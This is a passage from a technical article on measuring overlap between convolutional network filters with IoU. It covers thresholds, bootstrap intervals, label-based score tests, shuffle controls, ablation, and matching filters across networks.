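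Even with a strict comparison and no enlargement, a rarely active filter has a smaller mask than the others. If it's positive in 0.1% of cells, its IoU with a mask covering 0.5% of cells can't exceed 0.2. An IoU of 0.15 would be excellent for this pair but could easily be overlooked in a ranking of the whole layer. The program should therefore record the share of cells each mask actually covers and list separately any filter well below the target.

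Filters that activate this rarely may be unusual. Agrawal and colleagues found that 28% of the values in AlexNet's conv5 were positive, but that is an average, and a few filters could fall far below it. Such filters are more likely when the probe set is narrow. For example, a filter that responds to coral might rarely activate on photographs of city streets.

Thresholding the maps from before ReLU avoids ties at zero, so every mask covers its full 0.5% of cells. However, a rarely active filter then gets a negative threshold, and part of its mask marks cells that ReLU would set to 0. Overlap in those cells may mean little, since the next layer receives nothing from them.

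### How much the score depends on the images

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, estimates how much the pooled score would vary with a different set of similar images. The program draws as many images as the probe set contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then adds up the intersections and unions over the drawn images and computes their IoU. It repeats this process a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

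This needs only two counts per image:

```
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
n = len(shared)                       # shared, union: one cell count per image
scores = []
for _ in range(5000):
    pick = rng.integers(0, n, n)      # draw n images with replacement
    scores.append(shared[pick].sum() / union[pick].sum())
low, high = np.percentile(scores, [2.5, 97.5])
```

It is important to resample whole images rather than cells or pixels. Suppose that two filters each mark four cells on each of 20 images. On 10 images the masks coincide, and on the other 10 they don't touch. The pooled IoU is 40/120 = 0.33. Here are the intervals for three ways of resampling, assuming a 7×7 map enlarged to 224×224 pixels:

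| What is resampled | Number of units | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 20 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| Cells in the union | 120 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Pixels in the union | 122,880 | 0.331 to 0.336 |

The pixel interval is far too narrow because enlargement turns each cell into 1,024 pixels that carry the same information. Treating them as separate observations shrinks the interval by a factor of 32. Cells are not independent either, because in this example the four cells of a mask always match or miss together. If the probe set contains several frames from one video, or several crops of one photograph, the unit should be the whole group rather than the single image.

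*Metrics reloaded* recommends confidence intervals for all measures when the test set is small. For a given pair of filters, the relevant sample size is the number of images with an active cell, which can be much smaller than the probe set. On a 7×7 map with a 0.5% threshold, a filter whose non-empty masks average four cells is active on about 3,700 images in a probe set of 60,000, or about 61 in a probe set of 1,000.

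The resampling above keeps both activation thresholds fixed, although they also depend on the images. This hardly matters with a large probe set, but with a small one the program should recompute the thresholds in each round. Recomputing them takes longer because it needs the original activation values.

The precision of the threshold also limits how tight it can usefully be. The code from Bau and colleagues summarises each filter's values at 1,000 levels, about 0.1% apart. This spacing is fine enough for a threshold at the top 0.5%, but one at the top 0.05% would fall between the maximum and the next level down. Trying tighter thresholds for rare features, as suggested earlier, would require a finer summary.

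### Testing the remedies

An invented example shows what the usual remedies do. Each filter has a single peak on a 7×7 map. The peak has a value of 4, the four cells directly above, below and beside it have a value of 2, and all other cells have a weak background value of 0.2. The two peaks are in the same cell, in cells next to each other, or far apart:

| Measure | Same cell | One cell apart | Far apart |
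|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, threshold 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IoU, threshold 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One-cell tolerance, threshold 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft IoU, no threshold | 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Soft IoU of the amounts above 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |

Pooling over images handles empty masks, but it isn't in the table because it wouldn't change the top row. If two filters' activation regions at the tight threshold are one cell apart on every image, their pooled IoU is still 0.

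Pooling also gives large regions more weight. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) illustrates this with an image of one large structure and three small ones. A prediction that gets only the large structure right scores much better than one that gets only the three small ones right. Suppose two filters mark the same single cell on each of 30 images, but on one close-up they mark 20 cells each with none in common. Their pooled IoU is 30/70 = 0.43, even though their masks are identical on 30 of the 31 images. Checking how much of the union comes from the few images with the largest masks can reveal this problem.

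A looser threshold counts the near miss as partial overlap, as the second row of the table shows, but it also increases chance overlap and includes less specific responses. An earlier layer with a finer map would also provide more cells, but it has different filters. Larger input images make the maps finer without changing the filters, since convolutional layers accept any image size. But objects then appear larger than they did in training, and the filters may respond to them differently.

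Requiring a minimum mask size removes images on which a single cell determines the overlap. But if both masks must meet the minimum, the rule also removes images on which only one filter is active, which can inflate the score. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the related pair scored 0.25 over the 80 images on which at least one filter was active. Requiring each mask to contain at least one cell would leave 40 images and double the score to 0.50. Setting the minimum on the union of the two masks is safer, but it still favours close-ups and could exclude a filter for small objects altogether.

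Rabold and colleagues cleaned up their masks differently, keeping only the largest connected group of cells for each concept. This removes stray cells but also real regions. In a picture of a face, for example, it would normally keep one eye and drop the other. Two eye filters could then score 0 if one mask kept the left eye and the other kept the right.

A tolerance of one cell directly addresses the shift. Write $M^{+}$ for a mask extended by the eight neighbours of each active cell. The score is the share of cells in the two masks that have a partner in the same or a neighbouring cell:

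$$\frac{|M_A \cap M_B^{+}| + |M_B \cap M_A^{+}|}{|M_A| + |M_B|}$$

Without the extension, this is the Dice score. A program can still compare all pairs in a layer at once by multiplying the matrix of original masks by the matrix of extended ones. Segmentation research uses a similar score, the normalized surface distance, which measures how much of two outlines lies within a chosen distance of each other.

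The tolerance inflates scores on coarse maps, because a cell and its eight neighbours make up 18% of a 7×7 map. If active cells are scattered independently, the expected score for unrelated filters is about 4% with 0.5% masks, 37% with 5% masks and 87% with 20% masks. The ordinary Dice score would be 0.5%, 5% and 20%. The tolerance therefore works only with tight thresholds. It also treats an eye filter and a nose filter as duplicates whenever the two features are in neighbouring cells. The triangle inequality no longer holds, because three filters, each active in a different one of three consecutive cells, would give two perfect matches and one score of 0.

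Soft IoU compares the activation values themselves, so it has no threshold and no sudden jump from 1 to 0. But in the example, it gives two distant peaks a score of 0.31, all from the weak background. The pooled score for this unrelated pair rises to 0.82 over ten images, only one of which contains the peaks, because the two backgrounds match perfectly on the other nine. Subtracting a low threshold from every value first and setting negative results to 0 removes the background and reduces the score to 0. This seems better than soft IoU on the full maps, though it reintroduces a threshold and still depends on the scale of each filter's values.

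*Metrics reloaded* also suggests treating very small structures as a detection problem, scoring whether a method found the object rather than how well the outlines match. For filters, one could divide the number of images on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. The related pair among the 1,000 images would score 40/80 = 0.50. Small shifts don't affect this measure, but it ignores location, so it can't separate a filter for dogs from a filter for leashes.

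A reasonable starting point for most comparisons on coarse maps is pooled IoU without enlargement, computed with a strict "greater than" and an interval from resampled images. When a pair scores low, it is useful to calculate the score with the one-cell tolerance too. If the tolerant score is far above its own chance value while the IoU is close to 0, the filters are probably responding next to each other. Looking at a few images should then show whether they mark different parts of an object or the same part on either side of a cell border.

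## Checking that a high overlap means what it seems to mean

Two filters can have a high IoU over thousands of images, even without empty masks or enlargement errors, and still have little in common. Both may respond mostly near the centre of any image, or their score may be the highest of the 130,816 pairs in the layer by chance. They may also respond in the same places but affect the network's output quite differently. A confidence interval doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, so a high score needs further checks, starting with the formula.

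### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description such as "dog" fits a neuron. They did not compare filters with each other, but their tests can be applied to that fairly easily.

In their framework, every score is calculated from two lists with one entry per input. One list holds the neuron's activations and the other records whether the concept is present. The 19 earlier studies that fit this framework differ in the formula, the source of the concept labels, the probe set, and whether an entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a piece of text.

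A small example shows how the formulas can disagree. A neuron sees six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and responds only to the first three, so "pet" is the correct description:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall here is the share of the neuron's active images that show the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's images on which the neuron is active. (Some papers swap the two names.) "Animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect precision. Only IoU is highest for "pet" alone. People who judge a label by a filter's strongest images, as Network Dissection's raters did, measure something close to recall, so they can easily accept a label that is too broad.

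Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. The missing-labels test deletes each of the correct concept's positive labels with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many. Both changes make the description worse, so a sound score should fall. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted any fall of more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons on both tests, with real neurons and with idealised ones.

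For IoU, the outcome follows from a short derivation. Let γ be the share of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present, *b* the share where only the neuron is active, η the share where only the concept is present, and *d* the share with neither. Then IoU = γ/(γ + η + *b*). Deleting a share *p* of the labels gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{missing}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\gamma}{\gamma + (1-p)\,\eta + b}$$

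The whole of γ stays in the denominator because the neuron is still active on those inputs. Adding labels to a share *q* of the unlabelled inputs gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{extra}} = \frac{\gamma + qb}{\gamma + \eta + b + qd}$$

If a neuron matches its concept perfectly, *b* and η are both 0. Deleting half the labels then reduces the IoU to 1/2. Doubling the labels makes *qd* = γ, so the IoU is γ/(2γ), which is also 1/2.

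These results hold however rare the concept is. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree, barely changes when a rare concept is missing labels. If a concept appears in one input out of 10,000, deleting half its labels lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.99995, because nearly all inputs have neither the concept nor a response. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most failures to this kind of imbalance.

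They also ran the tests on eight groups of real neurons, taken from networks that classify objects, scenes and birds and from two language models. Here are the average shares of neurons for which each score fell:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| F1 (another name for Dice) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
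| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |

AUC is the chance that an input that activates the neuron shows the concept more strongly than an input that doesn't activate it. Like accuracy, it hardly changes when someone adds false labels to a rare concept.

Correlation passed only when the researchers computed it on all the inputs. With 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones, the extra-labels result dropped to 60.3%. Comparing two filters only on the images that activate them most would carry the same risk because it leaves out most of the images on which they might differ.

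IoU passes this test less reliably than the averages suggest. In the final layer of one scene classifier, deleting half the labels lowered the IoU for only 56.8% of neurons. The formula may explain why. Suppose a mask covers 0.5% of the inputs and lies entirely inside a label that covers 5%. The IoU is 0.10, and deleting half the labels reduces it only to 0.091, because the union shrinks almost as much as the intersection. IoU is therefore poor at detecting descriptions that are too narrow when a mask is much smaller than its label.

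Two features of the experiments also limit how far the results apply to filters. For neurons in hidden layers, the researchers took the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one, which favors IoU. The image tests used a single number per picture, so they don't test how well a score handles location. However, the random changes seem to be a fair substitute for real mistakes. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced them with real categories, the IoU still fell for 91.6% of neurons with narrower categories and 99.8% with broader ones.

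They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. They also ran a second experiment on neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neuron for a class. They scored every neuron-concept pair and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, precision 0.80, AUC 0.77 and recall 0.67. They suggest that scores based on yes/no masks lose information at the threshold, and that no single threshold suits every neuron.

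### The same tests for two filters

To apply the tests to two filters, one replaces the concept label with a second mask. The results below are a derivation from the formula, not a published experiment. Start with filter A's mask and compare it with four possible masks for filter B:

| Mask of filter B | IoU | Share of A inside B (recall) | Share of B inside A (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
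| A random half of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A plus an equal area elsewhere | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same size as A, sharing two-thirds | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Recall and precision, the two coverage ratios, distinguish cases that IoU does not. If masks A and B start out identical, precision stays at 1 when B loses half its area, and recall stays at 1 when B doubles. IoU falls to 0.5 in both cases, and it is also 0.5 for two masks of equal size that share two-thirds of their cells.

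Real pairs of masks rarely match perfectly. If two masks of equal size share a fraction *s* of their cells, their IoU is *s*/(2 − *s*). Randomly removing half the cells from one mask, or doubling its size by adding cells outside the other, changes the IoU to *s*/(3 − *s*). Either change lowers an IoU of 0.33 to 0.20.

When thresholds are loose, however, random extra cells can raise the IoU. This happens whenever *b*/*d* is larger than the IoU, because enough of the extra cells land inside the other mask. For example, two unrelated filters with 20% masks have an IoU of about 0.11, and doubling one mask with random cells raises it to about 0.15. So a rise in IoU after loosening one threshold is not evidence that the filters are related.

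The tests are also a convenient way to check a program. Given a filter's masks and a random half of the same masks, the program should return a pooled IoU of about 0.5. A much higher number could mean, for instance, that the program averages over images and scores empty pairs as 1. Passing this check does not show whether a particular pair of filters has a meaningful overlap.

### Controls for a particular pair

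The controls in this part come from reasoning about what IoU counts. They are not an established protocol for filters.

The most useful one is to pair the masks of different images. The researcher keeps filter A's masks in order, shuffles the order of filter B's masks, and recomputes the pooled IoU. Each filter keeps its mask sizes and its preferred positions, but the two masks in a pair no longer come from the same picture. Any overlap that remains comes from position preferences that the filters share, such as a tendency to respond near the centre or along the border. The average result over all possible shuffles doesn't even require shuffling. If filter A is active at cell *i* in $a_i$ of the *N* images and filter B in $b_i$, the expected number of shared cells is

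$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i b_i$$

and the baseline IoU divides this by the two total mask sizes minus the same number. Actual shuffles are still useful for showing how much the baseline varies.

Beating this baseline doesn't prove that two filters respond to the same thing, because they might just be active on the same pictures. A stricter version shuffles only among the images on which both are active. Here are three invented pairs on a 7×7 map, where each filter marks three of the nine central cells whenever it is active:

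| Pair | Observed IoU | Chance formula | Shuffled, all images | Shuffled, both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on every image, cells unrelated | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Active on the same 10% of images, cells unrelated | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Active on the same 10% of images, two of three cells shared | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

All three pairs look related when their overlap is compared only with the chance formula. The ordinary shuffle accounts for the overlap of the pair that is active on every image. The stricter shuffle also accounts for the overlap of the pair that merely responds to the same images. Only the pair with shared cells overlaps more than the stricter shuffle predicts.

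Another way to test whether location matters is to shift one mask by a cell or more within the same image, which moves the response but keeps the picture and the mask's shape. If filter B's mask moves one column sideways, the overlap drops from 0.50 to 0.11 for the pair with shared cells, and from 0.20 to 0.13 for the pair that only responds to the same pictures. A small drop suggests that both filters respond somewhere in the same broad area without matching cell by cell. Real masks tend to be clustered, so their overlap should fall more gradually than in this example, and it helps to try several distances. Wrapping the mask around the edge of the map keeps its size the same.

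Comparing a pair's IoU with those of random filter pairs from the same layer shows whether its overlap is unusually high. Many filters may respond more to objects than to blank sky, for example, which would give even an ordinary pair an IoU well above chance. If the median pair scores 0.08, a pair at 0.10 isn't remarkable, even though the chance value for 0.5% masks is 0.0025. The matrix product for the whole layer already contains the scores needed, but the comparison pairs should have masks of similar size. An untrained network with the same layers provides another baseline, since labelling methods also return labels for untrained filters.

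The best score from a large search is partly luck, so the final control is to choose the filter pair and both thresholds on one half of the images and calculate the reported IoU on the other half. *Net2Vec* also used held-out images for its comparisons.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on how misleading such a search can be. If *n* is the number of images on which the neuron is active or the concept is present, then with probability 1 − δ the measured IoU is within

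$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. Searching through *K* candidates replaces δ with δ/*K*. With 400 such images and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.07 for a pair chosen in advance and 0.11 for the best of 512 candidates. Reducing the second margin to 0.02 would take about 12,400 images. The formula covers the worst case and treats each image as one yes/no observation. For masks it is only a rough guide, and *n* should count images rather than cells, as in resampling.

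A score that converges quickly isn't necessarily a good one. In the simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy approached its true value with the fewest images, but it fails both label tests.

### Repeating the comparison on another probe set

Held-out images from the same collection share its habits, so they can't show whether an overlap depends on them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the collection matters for labels. They ran Network Dissection on one scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden as separate probe sets: ADE20K, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Of the 123 filters they labelled, about half received very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Some examples:

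| Filter | Label and IoU on ADE20K | Label and IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | TV, 0.086 |

Filter 9 probably kept the same meaning under a slightly different name. The labels for the other three are harder to reconcile. Those filters could respond to several unrelated things, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other. They suspect the labels differ because the two collections contain different mixes of pictures. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and only 0.5% of those in ADE20K.

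Part of this instability arises because the two collections use different vocabularies for their labels, but changing the pictures would also affect a direct comparison of two filters. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the network's training data, which is sensible for the main result. The second set should deliberately differ, for instance by showing the same objects against other backgrounds.

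The thresholds from the first collection can be kept for the new images or reset at the same quantile. Keeping them tests whether the filters still agree at the same activation levels, but the masks may grow or shrink. Resetting them keeps the masks equal in size, but may fill them with weak responses if the new images do not activate the filters strongly. If the IoU stays high under both rules, the overlap is unlikely to be specific to the first collection. If it drops sharply, the images that activate only one filter should help explain why.

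### What overlap doesn't say about function

Passing all these controls is good evidence that two filters respond in the same places, but they may do so for different reasons. In the earlier example, one filter responded to the colour green and the other to the texture of grass. Editing the pictures could distinguish such filters. If someone tints a lawn purple without changing its texture, only the colour filter should stop responding.

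Two filters with identical masks can also have opposite effects on the next layer. That layer applies separate weights to each activation map, so it might add twice filter A's value to a sum and subtract twice filter B's, even though their IoU is 1. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish between explaining which inputs activate a neuron and explaining how its activation changes the output, and they evaluate only the former. IoU likewise measures only whether two filters activate in the same places, not how they affect the output.

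The usual way to study a filter's effect on the output is ablation, the term for switching it off by setting its activations to zero. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues did this with the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. For each scene class, they used the training images to rank the filters by how much accuracy fell without them, then measured the effect of removing groups of filters on separate images. Accuracy for a single class means telling it apart from all the others, with 50% for guessing. The results for "ski resort" were:

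| Filters removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important filters had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Across all classes, removing the 20 most important filters reduced single-class accuracy to an average of 53.0%, close to guessing. This is strong evidence that accuracy on each class depends mostly on a few filters. It is weaker evidence about overlap, because Bau and colleagues chose the filters by their effect on accuracy, not by IoU. They found that filters important to many classes tended to have higher IoU scores, but this correlation across filters doesn't establish what any one of them does.

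*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects to Network Dissection mainly because a filter's overlap with a concept does not show what the filter does in the network. It holds that part of a network represents a concept only if the part activates together with the concept and removing it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. IoU measures only the first condition. For the second, the paper relies on ablations published by Zhou and colleagues in 2018, in which removing filters reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. It adds that up to 37 filters in one network matched "airplane", and suggests that removing all of them would probably have little effect on how well the network recognises airplanes. It also cites experiments in which discouraging filters from specialising in single classes improved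 performance, so a filter's close match with a concept may not be useful to the network.

The best reply comes from another experiment in the 2020 study, on a network that generates pictures of churches. Here Bau and colleagues did choose the filters by overlap, removing the 20 in one layer with the highest IoU for "tree". Over 10,000 generated pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings and other objects stayed as they were, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Forcing the 20 filters with the highest IoU for "door" to be active added doors to buildings, particularly where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky.

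This seems to answer the broader doubt about whether a high IoU has any connection with function, because overlap alone was enough to find filters in this network with a large and fairly specific effect on the matching object. The critique calls the group's earlier work on generating networks a strong step in the right direction. But the results don't refute its narrower claim that single filters don't represent concepts. The intervention needed 20 filters and still left nearly half the tree pixels. In another generating network, pictures often contained windows even though the filter that matched windows was inactive. A generating network is also a favourable case, because its filters help produce the object that the IoU compares them with. A classifier's filter, by contrast, may respond to a tree that has no bearing on the network's answer.

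No comparable experiment seems to exist for pairs of filters chosen by their overlap with each other, but the method would be simple. The researcher removes filter A alone, filter B alone, and then both, and records the change in accuracy for every class. If removing either filter lowers a class's accuracy by 1 percentage point and removing both lowers it by 12, the filters probably compensate for each other, as one would expect of near-duplicates. That would also explain why removing only one has so little effect. If removing A lowers accuracy on ski resorts and removing B lowers it on bakeries, the filters have different roles, however closely their masks agree. Repeating the test with random pairs of equally active filters would show how much of the loss comes from setting any two maps to zero, an input the later layers may never have received in training.

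## What filter comparison is used for, and which measure suits each job

Researchers compare filters to train them in groups, to find duplicates, and to find counterparts in other networks. Studies that match filters across networks tend to use correlation rather than IoU. Correlation works directly on the activation values, so it needs no threshold.

### Grouping filters during training

Varshneya and colleagues use overlap during training. Their method, Concept Group Learning, divides each layer's filters into equal groups before training and adds a penalty when filters in the same group respond in different parts of an image. The aim is for each group to learn one visual concept, not specified in advance, which several filters may capture more robustly than one.

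Ordinary masks don't work for this. Training adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the penalty, but a slight adjustment usually moves no cell across the threshold, so the IoU stays the same and gives no direction. Varshneya and colleagues therefore use a soft mask with values between 0 and 1:

$$\psi_i = \sigma\!\left(P_1\frac{a_i}{S} + P_2\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

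Here $a_i$ is the filter's value at cell *i* before ReLU, and *S* is the standard deviation of its values over the current batch of images. The sigmoid function σ maps high values to numbers near 1 and low values to numbers near 0, crossing 0.5 where $a_i = -(P_2/P_1)\,S$. All filters in the network share $P_1$ and $P_2$, so each filter's threshold is the same multiple of its own standard deviation. Network Dissection's quantile rule instead keeps the same share of cells for every filter.

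The distance between two soft masks is

$$D(\psi_1,\psi_2) = \frac{2\,\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}{\lVert\psi_1\rVert_1 + \lVert\psi_2\rVert_1 + \lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}$$

where the double bars add up absolute values over all cells. If every value is 0 or 1, then $\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1$ counts the cells that belong to exactly one mask, which is the union minus the intersection. The two mask sizes add up to the union plus the intersection. The denominator is therefore twice the union, and

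$$D = \frac{2\,(|A\cup B| - |A\cap B|)}{2\,|A\cup B|} = 1 - \mathrm{IoU}$$

For mask values between 0 and 1, the formula equals 1 minus the graded IoU, which is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones. This follows because the larger of two numbers *a* and *b* is (*a* + *b* + |*a* − *b*|)/2 and the smaller is (*a* + *b* − |*a* − *b*|)/2. With soft masks of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.1), the smaller values add up to 1.1 and the larger to 1.8, so the graded IoU is 0.61 and *D* is 0.39.

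Soft masks have the same weakness as other graded scores, because a sigmoid never reaches 0. Suppose two filters on a 13×13 map each have a value of 0.95 in four cells, with no cell in common, and 0.05 everywhere else. Their graded IoU is 0.54, and all of that overlap comes from the 0.05 background values. Training can also adjust $P_1$ and $P_2$, and if $P_1$ shrank to 0, every soft mask would be identical and the penalty would vanish without any filter changing.

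Comparing every pair in every group would be slow, so each training step samples random pairs, about three times as many as there are filters in a group. Varshneya and colleagues also tried to make each group resemble the matching group in the next layer, but this constraint was too strict and drove the filters to zero, so they dropped it. The full method also includes a spatial penalty, which keeps each filter's response concentrated around one place in the image. It replaces weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, with a block-norm regulariser that encourages a layer to rely on a few important groups.

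The first test used synthetic images of two shapes, each a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or green, which gives 15 concepts: three shapes, three colours and nine combinations. The network only had to learn whether a square was present. With weight decay, filters in its second layer matched 10 of the 15 concepts, but none of the three shapes on their own. With all three additions, they matched 14, including two of the shapes. When the training labels named every combination of shapes and colours, the network recovered the concepts well under either kind of training.

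On photographs, they counted unique detectors in Network Dissection's sense, summed over AlexNet's five convolutional layers. Places365 is a collection of scenes and ImageNet a collection of objects:

| Network and training images | Weight decay | Block norm only | All three additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 130 | 173 | 185 |
| AlexNet with batch normalisation, Places365 | 148 | 157 | 166 |
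| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 |

In the first row, 43 of the 55 additional detectors appear with the block norm alone, before any penalty on overlap. The last column adds the overlap and spatial penalties together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Varshneya and colleagues write that accuracy fell by less than 1 percent in each case, but their ImageNet figures show drops of 1.2 percentage points for both AlexNet and VGG-16. On Places365, AlexNet lost 0.7 points and VGG-16 lost nothing.

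The number of unique detectors also indirectly tests an overlap penalty, because filters that respond in the same places tend to share a label. A more direct test would be to compare the pooled IoU within groups with the IoU between groups, on images not used in training.

### Finding duplicates by shared inputs

The Jaccard index is the same calculation as IoU, but its sets can contain anything. Two studies from 2026 use it to look for redundancy by comparing sets of whole inputs instead of sets of cells.

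In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite another model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had about 6,100 features, and they kept the 64 strongest for each image. They arranged the features in hierarchies, for example with birds above chickens and chickens above roosters, hens and eggs. For pairs of features with the same parent, they then divided the number of images that activate both by the number that activate at least one.

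For a standard autoencoder on embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, the average score between such siblings was 0.024. For a variant trained with several levels of sparsity at once, it was 0.32. About 1,700 of that variant's features, roughly half of the 3,340 in its hierarchy, scored above 0.5 with their closest sibling. If features were active independently, each on 64/6,144 of the images, the score would be about 0.005, so chance clearly doesn't explain these results. Grandien and colleagues call the features only "potentially redundant" because the score can't separate very similar features from true duplicates. For example, a rooster feature and a hen feature could be active on many of the same farmyard photographs.

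A low score can be just as hard to interpret. In another variant, each active parent activates only one of its children, and the average score between siblings was 0.000. That rule probably explains the zero, so the score doesn't show that the features detect different things.

In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) gives each neuron a binary signature with one entry per input. An entry is 1 if the neuron's value for that input is above zero. Kutomanov compares the signatures using the Jaccard index. Computing the index for every pair becomes slow with thousands of neurons and millions of inputs, so Kutomanov estimates it with MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997 for comparing large sets.

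MinHash puts the inputs in a random order and records the first one that activates each neuron. Suppose neuron A is active on inputs 1, 4 and 5, and neuron B on inputs 2, 4 and 5. The first input in the random order that activates either neuron is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 5. If it is 4 or 5, MinHash records the same input for both neurons. Otherwise, it records different ones. The probability of a match is therefore 2/4, which is their Jaccard index. The fraction of matches over *K* random orders is an estimate of the index.

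Kutomanov derives how many orders are enough to rank two pairs of neurons correctly. If their Jaccard indices differ by δ and the acceptable probability of error is α, then

$$K \ge \frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\delta^2}$$

is sufficient. With 95% confidence, a difference of 0.1 takes 738 orders and a difference of 0.05 takes 2,952.

In a very small experiment, Kutomanov trained two networks with 32 hidden neurons each to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse, then compared their neurons on 16,000 points. MinHash estimates using 512 random orders were off by 0.014 on average, and a one-to-one pairing based on them agreed with the exact pairing for 28 of the 32 neurons. The listed distances between paired neurons average 0.180 with MinHash and 0.183 without it, but the text gives 0.170 and 0.156. The preprint also still has placeholders for some citations, so its numbers need some caution.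 The test doesn't show a memory saving either, because 512 MinHash values at 32 bits each take up 16,384 bits, slightly more than the 16,000-bit signatures they summarise. A substantial saving would require far more inputs.

Both studies count the inputs two filters share and ignore where in the image each filter is active. Suppose a wheel filter and a windscreen filter are each active on 1,000 street photographs, 900 of them the same. Their Jaccard index over images is 900/1,100 = 0.82, but on a fine enough map their pooled IoU could be close to 0. Pooled IoU is useful for shortlisting pairs of filters, since filters with a high pooled IoU usually share many images too, but it can't confirm that a shortlisted pair responds to the same thing.

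MinHash can also estimate pooled IoU if it randomly orders cells instead of images. This is unnecessary for a single layer, because the matrix product gives exact scores with little compute. With 512 random orders, the estimate of an IoU of 0.0025 has a standard error of about 0.0022, so MinHash can find near-duplicates but can't reliably distinguish a chance score from one twice as high.

### Matching filters across networks

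Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same filters. They trained four versions of AlexNet on ImageNet, all with an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. For filters in the same layer of two networks, they computed the Pearson correlation over every validation image and every position in the activation map:

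$$r = \frac{\sum_i (A_i-\bar A)(B_i-\bar B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i-\bar A)^2\,\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)^2}}$$

The bars denote each filter's average value. The correlation is 1 if one filter's values are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, about 0 if the filters are unrelated, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it doesn't depend on the scale of a filter's values.

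A table of scores doesn't yet say which filters belong together. Here is an invented one for three filters in each of two networks:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If each filter in the first network is paired with its best match, A1 and A2 are both paired with B1. Li and colleagues call this a semi-matching. A one-to-one matching gives every filter its own partner and makes the total score as high as possible. The best total is 1.7, from pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. This separates A1 from B1, although they have the highest score in the table. A third approach keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each filter is the other's best match. It keeps A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, and leaves A2 and B2 unmatched. A mutual pair can still be weak, as A3 and B3 correlate at only 0.3. All three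 approaches would work equally well on a table of IoU scores.

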